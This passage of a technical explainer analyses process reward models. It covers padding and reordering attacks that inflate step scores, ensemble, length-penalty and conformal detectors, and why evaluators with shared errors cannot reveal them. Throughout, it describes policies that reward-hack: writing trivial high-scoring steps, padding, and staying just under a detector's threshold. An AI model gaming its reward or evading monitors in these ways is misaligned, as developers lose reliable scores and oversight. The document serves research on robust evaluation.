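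Evidence on wordiness within a step is mixed. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them more verbosely, and the longer versions consistently scored higher. When Tiwari and colleagues made solutions wordier, the average score changed by only −0.01 for the Qwen PRM and −0.03 for Skywork. The results may differ because *CoLD* compared the scores of individual steps, while Tiwari and colleagues compared only the lowest or the last step score. A rise in any other step would not affect their results.

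### Other ways to combine step scores

Averaging is only one option, and the choice decides whether padding pays. Here is the effect of inserting two restatements, each scoring 0.95, before the last step of a solution whose four steps all score 0.70 and keep that score:

| Rule | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.78 | +12% |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 | none |
| Last step | 0.70 | 0.70 | none |
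| Product | 0.24 | 0.22 | −10% |
| Sum | 2.80 | 4.70 | +68% |

Summing step scores is the most dangerous way to combine them because the total has no upper limit. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Qwen model on a reward for correct answers plus the sum of a PRM's step scores. The model learned to write long strings of trivial steps. In one solution, the step "Solve" scored 0.93, and the total reached 146.42. Accuracy ended up lower than with the reward for correct answers alone. One of their remedies subtracts a constant from each step score and caps the result at 0, so extra steps can never add to the reward. The other rewards only the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, which keeps the total bounded.

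In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum. They credited each step with the lowest score from that step onwards, and gave no credit to steps after the lowest-scoring one. Training with the sum collapsed almost at once, because the policy learned to write only high-scoring introductory thinking steps, without solving the problem. With the minimum, the policy did about as well as one trained on checks of the final answer, and needed 30% as many training steps.

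Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step favours short solutions, because an extra step can lower the score but cannot raise it. The one-sentence outputs in Tiwari and colleagues' training run are an example.

Researchers do not agree on a standard rule for combining step scores, even for the same PRM. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which introduced the PRM of that name, takes the minimum, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies that PRM's step scores. *VersaPRM* (2025) considers the minimum, the last step and the average. *TrajSelector* (2025) averages step scores to choose among solutions. Sometimes the choice barely matters for ordinary selection. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the last step with the product for their own PRM and found average accuracies within about a point of each other.

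Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built the Qwen PRM, argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores measure. Some developers label a step by having a model complete the solution several times from that point and counting how often it reaches the right answer. The last score of a PRM trained on such labels already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same uncertainty repeatedly. If the labels instead record whether each step is right, the minimum or the product makes more sense. This matched their best-of-n tests, where the last score worked better for PRMs trained on completions, and the minimum and product worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a language model judge.

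### What the Qwen figure measures

This matters for the Qwen PRM's 47.6% inflation rate under padding. Zhang and colleagues multiply that PRM's step scores, and Tiwari and colleagues take the lowest. Under either rule, the inflation rate would be zero if restatements did not change the other steps' scores. The 47.6% therefore describes the Qwen PRM when its step scores are averaged, and a developer who uses the minimum should not expect the same problem.

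The rate may still be above zero when the minimum is used, because a restatement could raise the score of a weak step that follows it. Tiwari and colleagues edited existing steps and added none, so they did not test this. When they reordered the content within a step, the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.03 on average.

Averaging may also suit this PRM badly because Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first error from its training data. The average for a wrong solution therefore includes scores for a kind of step that the PRM was not trained on.

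Another experiment by Tiwari and colleagues gives some support for using the minimum score. They searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the small Skywork PRM, scored on the last step, the best string raised the average from 0.24 to 0.95. For the Qwen PRM, scored on the minimum, the average was 0.66 without a string and only 0.44 with the best one. The researchers suggest that the minimum prevented inflation, but the comparison has other possible explanations. The strings went before the solution for Qwen and after it for Skywork, and the larger Skywork PRM's average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, even though it was also scored on the last step.

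A minimum over steps takes the lowest step score within one PRM, while the conservative minimum takes the lowest score across evaluators. Suppose a PRM averages its step scores, and padding a solution raises its score from 0.70 to 0.78, while a critic gives both versions 1.0. The conservative minimum is the PRM's score, so it also rises from 0.70 to 0.78. It would not have risen if the PRM had used its lowest step score instead of the average. An ensemble can use both minimums.

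### Is reordering just noise?

If every step kept its score when it moved, reordering could not change the mean, the minimum, the product or the sum. It has an effect because a PRM scores each step in the light of what comes before. Shihab and colleagues model this effect as random noise:

score after the attack = S + η

Here S is the honest score and η is the noise, which averages zero and has no correlation with S or with correctness. Three facts then give the new correlation:

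1. The noise does not change the covariance between score and correctness.
2. The variance of the scores grows from σ_S² to σ_S² + σ_η².
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it shrinks as the scores spread out.

new correlation = old correlation × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²)

For Math-Shepherd, reordering lowered the correlation from 0.381 to 0.229. If noise alone caused this drop, the noise would have about 1.8 times the variance of the honest scores (σ_η²/σ_S² = (0.381/0.229)² − 1), and the standard deviation of the scores would rise by two thirds. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.50, so this is possible only if the honest scores had a standard deviation of 0.30 or less. Shihab and colleagues do not report these variances, so the formula remains untested.

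The paper's description of the scores also conflicts with the formula. It reports that reordering moved the corrupted solutions towards higher scores while the correct ones stayed roughly where they were, and it presents this as what the theorem predicts. But the theorem rules out an effect that depends on whether the solution is correct.

A shift of this kind would need to be only about a third of a standard deviation to lower the correlation from 0.381 to 0.229, assuming that half of the solutions are correct and that reordering raises the scores of all the wrong ones equally without adding noise. Both effects may contribute. The description needs some caution because it also calls the two groups well separated before the attack, whereas a correlation of 0.381 would put their averages only about three quarters of a standard deviation apart.

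The distinction matters most when a developer trains on these scores. Hou found that random errors largely cancel out in training but consistent ones do not. If reordering mainly helps wrong solutions, a policy could learn to arrange its steps so that the PRM fails to detect its mistakes.

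## How well ensemble flagging detected those attacks

Shihab and colleagues tried three simple defences against padding (inserted restatements) and reordering. They tested all three on Math-Shepherd, the PRM on which they judged the attacks' effects to be most pronounced:

| Defence | Padding: TPR / FPR | Reordering: TPR / FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble flagging | 19% / 5% | 34% / 6% | 0.72 |
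| Length penalty | 13% / 4% | 22% / 5% | 0.63 |
| Conformal abstention | 0% / 1% | 0% / 1% | 0.53 |

Ensemble flagging did best on both attacks but missed 81% of the padded solutions and 66% of the reordered ones. The researchers call its detection rates modest.

The researchers measured the false positive rates on the same 1,000 honest solutions they used to set the thresholds. On new honest solutions, the rates could easily be a percentage point higher or lower.

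A bigger problem is that the published formula for ensemble flagging cannot explain these results. Shihab and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy. The analysis of the three rules below is deduced from their formulas and reported numbers.

### The ensemble rule

Let x be the original solution and x′ the altered one. P is the PRM's score and C is the critic's. The rule flags x′ when

min(P(x′), C(x′)) > (1 + τ) · P(x)

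The constant τ sets how large a rise the rule tolerates, so τ = 0.1 allows 10%. Suppose the PRM gave the original solution 0.60. The limit is then 0.66, and four altered versions would fare like this (invented scores):

| PRM score of altered solution | Critic | Minimum | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | yes |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.63 | 1 | 0.63 | no |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | no |

This rule flags a solution when the minimum is high, which requires both scores to exceed the limit, whereas a veto treats a low minimum as suspicious. The only critic that Shihab and colleagues describe outputs 0 or 1, so the rule amounts to flagging a solution if the PRM's score rose by more than τ *and* the critic approves.

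For example, the second version in the table raised its PRM score by a quarter, but the rule doesn't flag it because the critic rejected it. The rule therefore misses an attack, though this is harmless if the developer also uses the minimum as the reward, because the solution then earns 0.

The critic can only remove flags. Without it, flagging every rise above 10% in the PRM's score would catch 22.4% of the padded solutions and 32.8% of the reordered ones, which are Math-Shepherd's inflation rates from the previous section. This would never flag an unaltered solution, since its score hasn't changed. Under the published formula, the critic therefore makes detection worse without preventing any false flags.

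The rule also requires the original solution. The researchers had both versions because they had made one from the other, but a developer scoring a policy's output usually has only that output. A policy that has learned to pad writes the padded solution from the start, so no unpadded original exists.

A developer could create a substitute by rewriting the output and scoring it again. A large drop would suggest that part of the score came from the wording or structure. Tiwari and colleagues similarly rephrased a trained policy's solutions, and the average reward fell. But they compared averages over many solutions, so their result gives no TPR or FPR for single outputs.

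### A ceiling on detection

With τ = 0.1, the rule's TPR cannot exceed the inflation rate, because a rise of more than 10% is one of the rule's two conditions. The reported TPR of 19% for padding is below the inflation rate of 22.4%. The reported 34% for reordering is slightly above the inflation rate of 32.8%, but that rate has a margin of error of 4.9 points, so chance could explain the excess.

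It is harder to explain why both TPRs are so close to the ceiling, because the critic would have had to approve nearly every inflated solution. About half of the benchmark's solutions are wrong, and Shihab and colleagues report that reordering moved the wrong ones towards higher scores, so a working critic should reject many of the inflated solutions. If it approved half of them, the TPRs would be 11% and 16%.

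A smaller τ would raise the upper limit, because the rule would also count smaller rises. The researchers give the settings for the other two defences alongside the results (α = 0.05 and λ = 0.02) but no value for τ.

More than three quarters of the padded solutions gained no more than 10% in score, so failing to flag them lets little inflation through. If every flag fell on a solution whose score had risen by more than 10%, the rule caught about 85% of such solutions (19 out of 22.4). That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who has both scores can find the inflated solutions by comparing them.

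However, some of the damage does not come from inflated scores. Padding lowered Math-Shepherd's average score and made its scores less informative about correctness. The rule does not flag attacks that push a correct solution down the ranking.

### Where the false flags could have come from

An unaltered solution has x′ = x, so its minimum score is at most P(x). This is below the flagging threshold, (1 + τ) · P(x), when P(x) and τ are positive, so the published rule can never flag it. The FPR on honest solutions should therefore be exactly zero, but Shihab and colleagues report 5% and 6%.

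The AUROC of 0.72 doesn't fit a comparison with unaltered solutions either. Suppose that the critic approves a share a of attacked solutions and the same share of unaltered ones, which is reasonable because the attacks are meant to preserve correctness. Let u be the share of attacks that raise the PRM's score at all, and suppose this doesn't depend on the critic's verdict. The suspicion score is the minimum divided by the PRM's score for the original. Now draw one attacked and one unaltered solution at random:

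- With probability a², the critic approves both. The attacked solution looks more suspect with probability u.
- If the critic approves only one, that one looks more suspect. It is the attacked solution half of the time.
- If the critic rejects both, they tie at 0, which counts as half.

Adding these up gives

AUROC = a² · u + (1 − a²)/2 = 0.5 + a² · (u − 0.5)

If the critic approves half of all solutions, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.625, even if every attack raises the score. For the AUROC to reach 0.72, the critic would have to approve at least 66% of solutions, and at 66% every attack would have to raise the score. Even if the critic approved every solution, 72% of the attacks would have to raise the score.

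The researchers must therefore have compared the honest solutions with something other than their own unaltered scores, or used a different rule. There are several candidates:

- **A harmless rewrite of the same solution.** The researchers used neutral filler text as a control elsewhere in the study. If they used such rewrites here, the 5% would be the share of harmless edits that raised the score past the limit and also had the critic's approval. Different rewrites for each attack could also explain why the FPR is 5% in one column and 6% in the other. One threshold and one set of honest scores would give a single figure.
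- **Another honest solution to the same problem.** The benchmark started with five solutions per problem. But when two honest solutions are drawn at random, each is equally likely to have the higher score. A 5% FPR would then need a very large τ or a critic that rejects most solutions, and either would make it difficult to catch a third of the reorderings.
- **A fixed cut-off based on honest scores.** This would flag the honest solutions with the highest minimums. A TPR of 34% would mean that a third of the reordered solutions scored higher than 94% of honest ones, which conflicts with the researchers' own statement that the attacks kept scores within the honest range.
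- **A one-sided disagreement flag.** This would flag a solution when its PRM score exceeds the ensemble minimum by more than τ, and it would need no original. With a critic that answers 0 or 1, it flags whatever the critic rejects. If half of the honest solutions were wrong, a critic that rejected only 5% of them could have a correlation with correctness of at most 0.23, yet Shihab and colleagues report 0.34. This reading works only if most of the 1,000 honest solutions were correct.

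The numbers best fit a comparison with harmless rewrites, but that is a guess. The theory in Afrin and Shihab's later work on ensembles concerns weighted averages of scores, so it doesn't show which comparison the earlier test made. Shihab and colleagues refer to a release of their prompts and scripts. If that release includes a flagging script, the script would show which comparison they used.

The choice matters to anyone using the detector, because a 5% FPR on harmless rewrites does not imply a 5% FPR on ordinary outputs. A developer who applied the published formula with the original score available would get no false flags.

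### Conformal abstention looks for low scores

Shihab and colleagues also set a conformal threshold on the PRM's score alone. Their suspicion score is −P(x), and q is the value that 95% of the honest solutions stay at or below. The detector abstains, which in this test counts as a flag, when

−P(x′) > q

Because of the minus sign, the rule flags low PRM scores. It cannot detect inflation, which moves scores away from the flagged range. For example, if 5% of honest solutions score below 0.30, the rule flags anything below 0.30. An attack that raises a score from 0.60 to 0.75 is not flagged, and one that raises a score from 0.28 to 0.35 removes a flag that the original solution would have received.

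The researchers' other explanation for the near-zero detection rate is that the attacks only move scores within the honest range. This is probably also right, and it means that reversing the sign would not help much. A reversed rule that flagged scores above 0.93, for example, would still miss the rise from 0.60 to 0.75, and it would flag the 5% of honest solutions with the highest scores.

The AUROC of 0.53 also shows that Math-Shepherd's score alone hardly separates attacked solutions from honest ones. This is unsurprising, because padding lowered the average score by 0.027 and reordering raised it by 0.021, both small shifts compared with the ordinary variation between solutions.

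The conformal method works with any suspicion score, and the one Shihab and colleagues used contained almost no information about these attacks. These results therefore don't count against the method in general. A developer could instead apply it to the gap between the PRM and a critic, or to the change in score after a rewrite.

The reported false positive rate of 1% is also puzzling. A threshold set at α = 0.05 should flag about 5% of the solutions used to set it. Tied scores could lower the rate, but averages of step probabilities rarely tie. The researchers also cite a stricter framework, Learn Then Test, which chooses thresholds that meet an error limit with high confidence. With 1,000 solutions and 95% confidence, that kind of safety margin would lower the rate to about 4%, still well above 1%.

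### The length penalty hides padding

The remaining defence subtracts 0.02 from the PRM's score for every step in the solution. Writing k for the number of steps,

L(x) = P(x) − 0.02 · k

The rule flags the altered solution if L(x′) > (1 + τ) · L(x). It uses no critic.

Shihab and colleagues present this as a defence aimed at padding, but the formula makes padding harder to flag. Take the earlier example of a four-step solution whose average rises from 0.70 to 0.78 after two restatements:

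| | PRM score | Steps | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Padded | 0.78 | 6 | 0.66 |
| Rise | 12% | | 7% |

With τ = 0.1, the raw scores would trigger a flag but the penalised scores do not, because the penalty cancels part of the rise that the detector tests for.

For an attack that adds m steps, rearranging the rule gives

P(x′) > (1 + τ) · P(x) + 0.02 · (m − τk)

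The last term is the effect of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, it makes flagging harder whenever m is more than a tenth of k, so even one restatement is harder to flag in a solution with fewer than ten steps.

Reordering adds no steps, so m is 0 and the penalty means a smaller rise in the raw score is enough to trigger a flag. Suppose reordering raises the raw score of a six-step solution from 0.60 to 0.65. That is a rise of 8.3%, which is within the limit. The penalised score also rises by 0.05, from 0.48 to 0.53, but because it starts lower, the rise is 10.4%, which triggers a flag.

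The penalty caught 22% of the reordered solutions and only 13% of the padded ones. These results fit the formula better than they fit the researchers' description. The researchers write that the penalty cannot address reordering because reordering does not change the length.

The penalised score can also fall below zero, which would produce false flags. An honest ten-step solution with a PRM score of 0.15 has a penalised score of −0.05. Multiplying by 1.1 gives a limit of −0.055, and the rule flags the solution because −0.05 is above that limit. The rule would flag every honest solution whose PRM score is below 0.02 times its number of steps. These are long solutions with very low scores, so a developer would have little reason to suspect them of inflation. Such flags could account for some or all of the 4% and 5% FPRs, but the ensemble rule can't produce false flags in this way.

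The TPRs reported for reordered solutions, 34% for the ensemble rule and 22% for the length rule, are especially hard to reconcile with the formulas. The ensemble rule flags a reordered solution only if the PRM's score rises by more than τ and the critic approves. The length rule needs only a slightly smaller rise, without the critic's approval. With the same τ, it must therefore flag every reordered solution that the ensemble rule flags, and its TPR must be at least as high. Either the researchers used different values of τ, although both formulas have the same symbol, or at least one of the detectors they ran was not the one they published.

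Length penalties make more sense as a correction to the score. In the example, the penalty cuts the policy's gain from padding from 0.083 to 0.043. In *CoLD*, Zheng and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to each step's length in tokens when a PRM chose the best of 16 solutions. Across the three models that wrote the solutions, the chosen ones became 6% to 14% shorter, while average accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

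Their full method did better. It adds a second network that learns to track length, and the PRM's training discourages correlation between its score and length. When selecting a solution, the method uses the second network's output to estimate the length bias, then subtracts both that estimate and the fixed penalty from the score. The chosen solutions became 21% to 41% shorter, and accuracy rose by 1.1 to 3.6 points. A fixed penalty per token evidently removes only part of the problem, perhaps because a wordy style affects the score in ways that a token count does not capture.

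Shihab and colleagues suggest that a usable defence would probably combine a penalty with an ensemble. If their two detectors never flagged the same solution, flagging every solution that either one flagged would catch 32% of the padding and 56% of the reordering, with false positive rates of 9% and 11%. The real gain would be smaller, because both detectors respond to a rise in the same PRM's score and so must often flag the same solutions.

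### What an AUROC of 0.72 means

An AUROC of 0.72 may sound like the mark of a reasonable detector. To see what it would cost to catch most attacks, suppose that the suspicion scores of attacked and honest solutions follow normal distributions with the same variance. The two averages must then be √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.72) = 0.82 standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the threshold gives these trade-offs:

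| Attacks caught | Honest solutions flagged |
|---|---|
| 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 68% |

The detector would have to flag about half of all honest solutions to catch four in five attacks. No threshold avoids this, because the distributions for attacks and honest solutions overlap too much.

The calculation is only a rough guide because the real scores may not be normally distributed. At an FPR of 6%, it predicts a detection rate of 23%, but Shihab and colleagues measured 34% for reordering. When fitted to the measured FPR and detection rate for each attack, the same model gives an AUROC of 0.71 for padding and 0.79 for reordering. The researchers report one AUROC per defence, which probably pools attacks of unequal difficulty.

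*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of reward hacking, warns that this kind of pooling can raise a detector's AUROC for ranking easy attacks from one source above easy honest outputs from another, even if the detector does poorly within each source. The benchmark therefore also reports the average of the per-source AUROCs.

AUROC also reveals little about the false flags at a given threshold. GPT-5 Nano, used as a detector, had a pooled AUROC of 0.817, yet it flagged 35.3% of harmless responses at the common threshold of 0.5 because it gave almost everything a high suspicion score. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash flagged 2.2% and 3.5%. A higher threshold would have reduced GPT-5 Nano's false flags without changing its AUROC. Ensemble flagging in *EST-PRM* has a lower AUROC but a strict threshold, so its weakness is missed attacks rather than false flags.

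Comparing the defences fairly also requires equal FPRs, but the length penalty's were one percentage point lower than the ensemble's. Normal curves fitted to the length penalty's measured rates suggest that it would have caught about 15% of padding at an FPR of 5% and 25% of reordering at an FPR of 6%. The ensemble's lead would then shrink from 6 to 4 percentage points on padding and from 12 to 9 on reordering.

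### If one output in a hundred is attacked

Suppose that a developer runs the ensemble detector on 100,000 outputs and that 1,000 of them are attacked, all in the same way. If the measured rates carry over:

| | All attacks are padding | All attacks are reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 190 | 340 |
| Attacks missed | 810 | 660 |
| Honest outputs flagged | 4,950 | 5,940 |
| Share of flags that are real | 3.7% | 5.4% |
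| Attacked share of the outputs that pass | 0.85% | 0.70% |

With reordering, the detector flags about 17 honest outputs for every attack it catches. At two minutes per flag, a person would need 209 hours to review all 6,280 flags. Discarding the flagged outputs without review would save that time, but the developer would lose 6% of the honest outputs to reduce the attacked share from 1% to 0.70%.

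Attacks would have to be much more common before most flagged outputs were attacks. The break-even point is where TPR · p = FPR · (1 − p), with p the share of outputs that are attacks, which gives 15% for reordering and 21% for padding. A policy that is learning an exploit could well exceed those shares, but an ordinary stream of outputs probably would not.

The detector might be more useful for monitoring a whole training run. It flags 6% of outputs when none are attacked. If the policy starts to exploit reordering in 10% of its outputs, the flag rate rises to 0.1 × 34% + 0.9 × 6% = 8.8%. In a batch of 1,000 independent outputs, the standard error is about 0.75 percentage points, so this rise would stand out. If the policy exploited reordering in only 1% of outputs, the flag rate would be 6.3%, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. This use also depends on the FPR staying at 6%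 as the policy changes.

### One PRM and fixed attacks

The defence results cover only one PRM, and the other PRMs in the study reacted so differently to the same attacks that the detection rates are unlikely to apply to them. Under the published rule with τ = 0.1, the detection rate of ensemble flagging cannot exceed the PRM's inflation rate. For padding, this limit ranges from 1.9% with RLHFlow to 47.6% with the Qwen PRM.

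Shihab and colleagues list other limits. All the problems were mathematical, so the results may not apply to code or dialogue. People checked only 500 of the attacked solutions, and the defences were simple and did not adapt. The defence results also leave out the confident-words attack, which changed Math-Shepherd's scores least. Only 6.5% of those attacks raised the score by more than 10%, so the published rule would have had little to detect.

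The most important limit is that the researchers fixed the attacks in advance and did not adapt them to avoid a flag. Tiwari and colleagues set out four requirements for a robust PRM:

- its reward should not change when an edit keeps the meaning;
- it should drop when an edit breaks the logic;
- it should stay bounded when someone adds adversarial text;
- a policy that trains on it should become more accurate.

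Detecting padding and reordering addresses only the requirement about edits that keep the meaning. A policy that trains on the score can violate the last requirement in ways that no list of edits covers. For example, one policy earned a perfect reward from the Qwen PRM with a single introductory sentence. A policy can also learn to stay within the detector's limits. If flagged outputs lose their reward and the rule tolerates a 10% rise, the policy can still gain reward from every change that raises its score by 9%.

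## Why evaluators that share an error cannot reveal it

Taking the lower of two scores works only if at least one evaluator scores the exploit correctly. If both overrate it, their scores look just like those of two accurate evaluators judging good work.

### Two explanations for the same scores

Suppose two evaluators each give a solution 0.8. If its true quality is 0.8, both are right, but if it is 0.3, both are 0.5 too high. The minimum, the mean and the gap between the scores are the same in both cases.

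Scoring more solutions doesn't help. Here are two solutions to one problem, with invented scores:

| | Score from both evaluators | True quality, case 1 | True quality, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Solution B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Best-of-n selects A. In case 1, A is the better solution, and the evaluators make no errors. In case 2, A is the worse solution, but both evaluators overrate it by 0.3 and underrate B by 0.3. A developer who sees only the scores cannot tell which case applies.

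In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab prove this for any number of evaluators. Let h be any quantity that varies between outputs and averages zero over them. In the table, h is −0.3 for A and +0.3 for B. Adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves every score unchanged:

sᵢ = q + eᵢ = (q + h) + (eᵢ − h)

The algebra shows that no statistic of the scores, including the mean and the minimum, can detect an error that all the evaluators share. To detect such an error, the developer needs either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise. CARE, one of the combination rules compared in the same paper, relies on assumptions about what the evaluators have in common, so its corrections are only as good as those assumptions.

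### Disagreement measures individual error

As before, each evaluator's error can be split into a shared part c and an individual part uᵢ. If these parts are independent, k evaluators have

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

average disagreement = (k − 1)/k · Var(u)

Disagreement here is the variance of the k scores around their mean. The shared error c does not appear in it, because c moves all the scores together. Two ensembles of four evaluators show what follows, if each evaluator's error has a variance of 1:

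| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Average disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared error | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Mostly individual error | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

The ensemble that disagrees more has the more accurate mean. A developer who preferred evaluators that usually agree would choose the worse ensemble.

The last two columns add up to 1, which is each evaluator's total error variance. A developer who knew that total could subtract the disagreement to get the shared part. But measuring the total requires knowing the true quality, which the developer doesn't know.

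Disagreement between evaluators can still help catch ordinary errors, many of which are specific to one evaluator. It is a poor way to find errors in the outputs that remain after training on the ensemble's score, because that training tends to remove outputs that any evaluator scores low and keep those that all of them overrate.

### How many evaluators an ensemble is worth

If every pair of evaluators has the same error correlation r, the mean of k scores is as accurate as the mean of a smaller number of independent ones:

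effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Four evaluators with r = 0.5 are worth 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. Adding evaluators soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r:

| Correlation r | 2 evaluators | 4 evaluators | 9 evaluators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

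Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective number for four of the five reward models from their comparison of rules as 1.56 on solutions from one small language model and 1.49 on solutions from another. An effective number of 1.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, so adding more evaluators with errors this similar could not raise it above 1.8.

The same paper explains a weakness in the estimate. The researchers had no measure of true quality, so they compared the four models' scores with those of a fifth reward model, built on Llama. Any noise in the fifth model's scores looks like an error that the other four share. Suppose the four models' errors were independent, and each model's error and the fifth model's noise had a variance of 1. Each measured error would then have a variance of 2 and each pair a covariance of 1, so r would appear to be 0.5 and the effective number 1.6. Noise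 in the fifth model alone could therefore produce a figure close to the reported one.

The ensemble can also look better than it is. If the comparison model overrates the same outputs as the other four, the subtraction removes the shared error from the measurement.

Afrin and Shihab propose measuring evaluators' errors against two comparison sources whose own errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators'. Each source's noise then drops out of the covariance between the two sets of measured errors. This worked in simulation, but the condition is hard to meet with real models. The choice of source also matters: two held-out reward models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

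### Searching more candidates

Best-of-n selects for overrated outputs, and a larger search finds worse ones. For an ensemble that averages its scores, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overstatement of the selected output, which is its score minus its true quality:

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v · log n)

Here n is the number of candidates, log is the natural logarithm, and b is the average of the evaluators' constant errors on that problem, which do not affect which candidate wins. The quantity v limits how widely the mean's error varies between candidates. For normal errors it equals the variance, σ² divided by the effective number. With b = 0, the bound is:

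| Candidates | One evaluator | Four, worth 1.5 | Four independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67σ | 1.36σ | 0.83σ |
| 32 | 2.63σ | 2.15σ | 1.32σ |
| 1,024 | 3.72σ | 3.04σ | 1.86σ |

Four evaluators that are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones have about the same bound with 4 candidates as four independent evaluators have with 32. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, n, and going from 32 to 1,024 raises it by only 41%. The bound on the loss of true quality, compared with the best candidate in the search, is twice the square-root term.

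In the researchers' tests with 32 candidates, using four reward models instead of one reduced the measured overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. All these figures are on a standardised scale and use the Llama-based model as the comparison. An ensemble can therefore reduce the overstatement in the winner's score without choosing a much better winner.

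The bound assumes that very large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. When a search adapts to earlier scores, the bound applies only if this remains true at every step. A policy in training breaks that condition when it finds a kind of output that the evaluators badly overrate, so the bound's slow growth can't be relied on during training.

It also applies to averages with fixed weights. The minimum has no fixed weights, because it may come from a different evaluator for each output. The identification result still covers the minimum because it covers anything a developer can calculate from the scores.

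### The floor under a veto

A veto needs a separate calculation. Suppose no evaluator in the ensemble can recognise a share π of the bad outputs, and each evaluator independently accepts a share a of the rest. With k evaluators, the veto wrongly accepts

π + (1 − π) · aᵏ

of the bad outputs. The second term shrinks towards zero as k grows, but π stays. If π is 10%, false acceptance remains above 10% however many evaluators the developer adds.

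Suppose each evaluator accepts 30% of bad outputs, as in the earlier example, but 10 of those 30 percentage points come from a blind spot they all share. Three evaluators together then accept 11.0% of bad outputs and five accept 10.05%, whereas five independent evaluators would accept 0.24%. The fourth and fifth evaluators together catch fewer than one additional bad output in a hundred, and they also add false objections to good outputs.

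With five evaluators, more than 99% of the bad outputs that earn a reward come from the blind spot. Training on those rewards will make the policy produce more such outputs, so π can grow well beyond its original 10%.

Developers might hope to estimate π from how often pairs of evaluators fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that this fails for three or more models. An example with three evaluators makes the reason clear. Each column gives the share of bad outputs that a certain number of evaluators miss, divided equally among the possible combinations:

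| Evaluators that miss the bad output | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25% |
| Exactly one | 75% | 0% |
| Exactly two | 0% | 75% |
| All three | 25% | 0% |

In both ensembles, each evaluator misses half of the bad outputs and any two evaluators both miss a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet a veto accepts 25% of the bad outputs in ensemble A and none in ensemble B. With only two evaluators, their error rates and correlation determine how often both fail.

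Chen measured joint failure in 67 language models from 21 providers. On 330 competition problems from MATH-500, all 67 models got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Chen also tested a simpler version of that statistical model on smaller, randomly drawn groups. Its prediction was right for pairs but fell further below the actual rate as the groups grew, and for the full set the actual rate was about 2.5 times the prediction.

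These models were solving problems rather than judging solutions, so 5.2% does not estimate a veto's minimum failure rate. A model that cannot solve a problem may still spot a mistake in someone else's attempt, and an error in the answer key would look like a joint failure too. Joint failure also depends on the answer format. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong when answering freely, and none that every model got wrong when the same questions were multiple-choice. A critic that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" has even fewer options, so even a guess will sometimes reject a bad output.

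### Five reward models with the same habits

The best-known evidence of shared error in reward models comes from a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, who tested whether evaluators that start out more different make a better ensemble. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

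They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these. The members of a pretrain ensemble each came from a different pretraining run, while the members of a fine-tune ensemble all came from the same one.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to the training data, but they differed when they chose among a policy's outputs. Pairs of the largest reward models selected the same summary out of 16 candidates 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 40% if they did not.

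The main comparison used best-of-64 on summaries of Reddit posts. The win rate is the share of posts for which the selected summary beat an ordinary one from the same policy, with a larger reward model as the judge. A single reward model of the largest size averaged 85.3%. The ensembles did better:

| Rule | Pretrain ensemble | Fine-tune ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% |
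| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% |

Taking the minimum score was the worst rule for the pretrain ensemble, but it still did better there than any rule did with the fine-tune ensemble. So separate pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule. With the smallest models, the minimum slightly beat the mean in the pretrain ensemble (72.7% against 72.1%), which fits the idea that conservative rules help most when individual evaluators are unreliable.

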